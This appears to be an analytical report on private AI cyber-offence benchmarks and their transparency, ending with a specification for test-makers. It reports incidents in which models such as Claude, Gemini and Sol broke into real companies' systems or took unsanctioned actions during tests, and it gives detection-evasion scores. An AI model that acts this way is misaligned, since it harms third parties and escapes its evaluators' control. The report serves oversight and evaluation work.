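Some FrontierCyber challenges use old software with a known vulnerability, and others require finding a new one (a zero-day). Irregular distinguishes the two kinds within the benchmark, but its published totals combine them, so readers can't tell how many of Astra's 86 successes involved a zero-day. The company describes several that did.

The defences vary too. In one case Astra used a new flaw to run its own code inside a common browser's engine, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox that normally confines such code. An attack on an ordinary user would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox. Irregular found no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's specialists reported that Astra had broken through a hardened browser in assessments they led. Both can be true, because specialists can change course and keep going, while a benchmark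 run has a fixed starting point and budget. A regulator therefore shouldn't treat Astra's failures on FrontierCyber as the limit of what it can do.

### Secrecy and outside checks

Irregular's third suite, the Atomic Challenges, shows what outsiders lose when a test is private. It has 22 short tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on it for both reports.

| Average success | Sol, first report | Sol, second report | Astra |
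|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on simulated networks | 98% | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 91% | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 56% | 51% | 52% |

Sol's scores fell by four to six points between the reports. Sol solved all 22 tasks at least once in the first report, while Astra solved only 20 in the second. Astra never failed in the first two categories, so both of the tasks it missed must concern evasion. Astra may be worse at those tasks than Sol, or Irregular may have changed the tasks, the harness or the number of attempts. If the benchmark were public, someone could rerun the two tasks to find out.

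A test-maker can allow some checking without publishing live items. It can release retired tasks and their graders. It can also publish a digital fingerprint of the test before the runs, which reveals nothing about the items but lets an inspector confirm later that nobody changed them.

Confidential inspection goes further. Anthropic has given METR access to transcripts, and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information, for an eight-week investigation of security incidents during its tests. The investigation covers the models' conduct rather than their scores, but an auditor of a private benchmark would need the same kind of access.

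### Live internet access

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that some scenarios lose realism without controlled internet access and may then fail to reveal how criminals could misuse a model. Internet access can also lead to harm, as it did in the break-in at Hugging Face and several other incidents in 2026.

In its July evaluation, AISI deliberately left internet access open and counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test. AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters, so the result doesn't describe the models customers can buy.

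Other evaluators connected models to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had entered the systems of three real organisations. All six took place in environments run by Irregular. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the prompts wrongly told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. In the worst case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

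OpenAI, Meta and Google later also disclosed incidents in Irregular's tests. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May, according to Constantin (2026) in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. Meta's model exploited a flaw in another company's service, according to Pardesi and Dey (2026) in *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company*.

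Irregular says all these disclosures concern one issue in a single scenario, whose invented company name happened to match a real website. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of three incidents in three different scenarios. Irregular has not published a total, one of the complaints in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told the outlet that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

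Irregular doesn't name the suite that contained the scenario, but its description of the suite closely matches that of CyScenarioBench. Irregular says it disabled the affected scenario, which could explain why the number of scenarios in CyScenarioBench's results fell from 11 to 10 between the reports on Sol and Astra, but the company hasn't confirmed the connection.

These incidents also affect the scores. A model that attacks the wrong company isn't attempting the task, so its result doesn't measure the intended skill. In AISI's test, one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the runs weren't independent. A model can also lose marks for behaving well. One of Anthropic's research models stopped its attack when it realised the target was real, and an automatic scorer would record that as a failure.

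Reading a sample of transcripts wouldn't reliably have caught the problem. Someone who read 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of the six. Irregular says its tests usually have to be finished in 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time for reading. A technical block on outside connections works no matter how rare the behaviour is.

As a compromise, the evaluator can give the model a stored copy of the manuals, software packages and web pages that an attacker would probably use, and block everything else. This also makes the test more repeatable, since every model sees the same pages. The copy leaves out whatever the evaluator didn't think to include, and a challenge like the one with the 55-minute-old repair would disappear. For most purposes, those losses are acceptable. If a test needs live access, somebody should watch the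 runs as they happen and be able to stop them, as AISI now plans to do.

Checking that a task is possible is also a safety measure. In several of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the model to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. AISI doesn't think this fully explains what the models did, but it will now check that its tasks can be solved by the intended route. FrontierCyber can't offer that assurance for challenges nobody has solved, so those challenges most need a closed network.

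### A specification for the test-maker

NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, advises outside evaluators to decide what a test is for before choosing tasks and designing runs. The specification below starts with the test's purpose. The right-hand column applies the specification to FrontierCyber, using what Irregular has published about the benchmark and the Astra results.

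| Requirement | FrontierCyber |
|---|---|
| 1. State what the score should predict, and report different skills separately | Partly met. The purpose is clear, but the total combines new discoveries with known vulnerabilities |
| 2. Say which items had a public solution or repair on the day of the run | Not met. Irregular marks known vulnerabilities internally but gives no count |
| 3. Show that every item has a solution | Met only for challenges that somebody has solved |
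| 4. Run the grader on a target nobody has attacked, and against an agent told to cheat | No such test reported |
| 5. List what the model can reach on the network, block the rest and monitor the runs | Not shown. Irregular promises better controls and monitoring but hasn't described them for this benchmark |
| 6. Report the harness, budget, number of attempts, refusals and margin of error | Mostly not met. The report on Sol explains that Irregular used the best harness and no deployment filters, but the report on Astra gives none of these details |
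| 7. Have people review the transcripts, and publish both the pass rate and the solve rate | Partly met. Experts inspect solutions, but Irregular publishes one total and doesn't say how many passes it rejected |
| 8. Freeze the version, test the compared models at the same time and publish the dates | Partly met. Astra and Sol had the same snapshot, but the report doesn't date the runs |
| 9. Let an independent body inspect the items and transcripts | None announced |

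Irregular could fill most of these gaps without revealing any test items, because the missing information is counts, dates and settings. It may already give its clients some of this information, so a buyer should ask for it in the contract, along with the right to show it to an auditor.

The third requirement is different because nobody can prove in advance that an untouched phone has a flaw. A buyer or regulator who needs to interpret failures as well as successes should supplement FrontierCyber by commissioning a range with a known solution, and have a human expert complete the range first.
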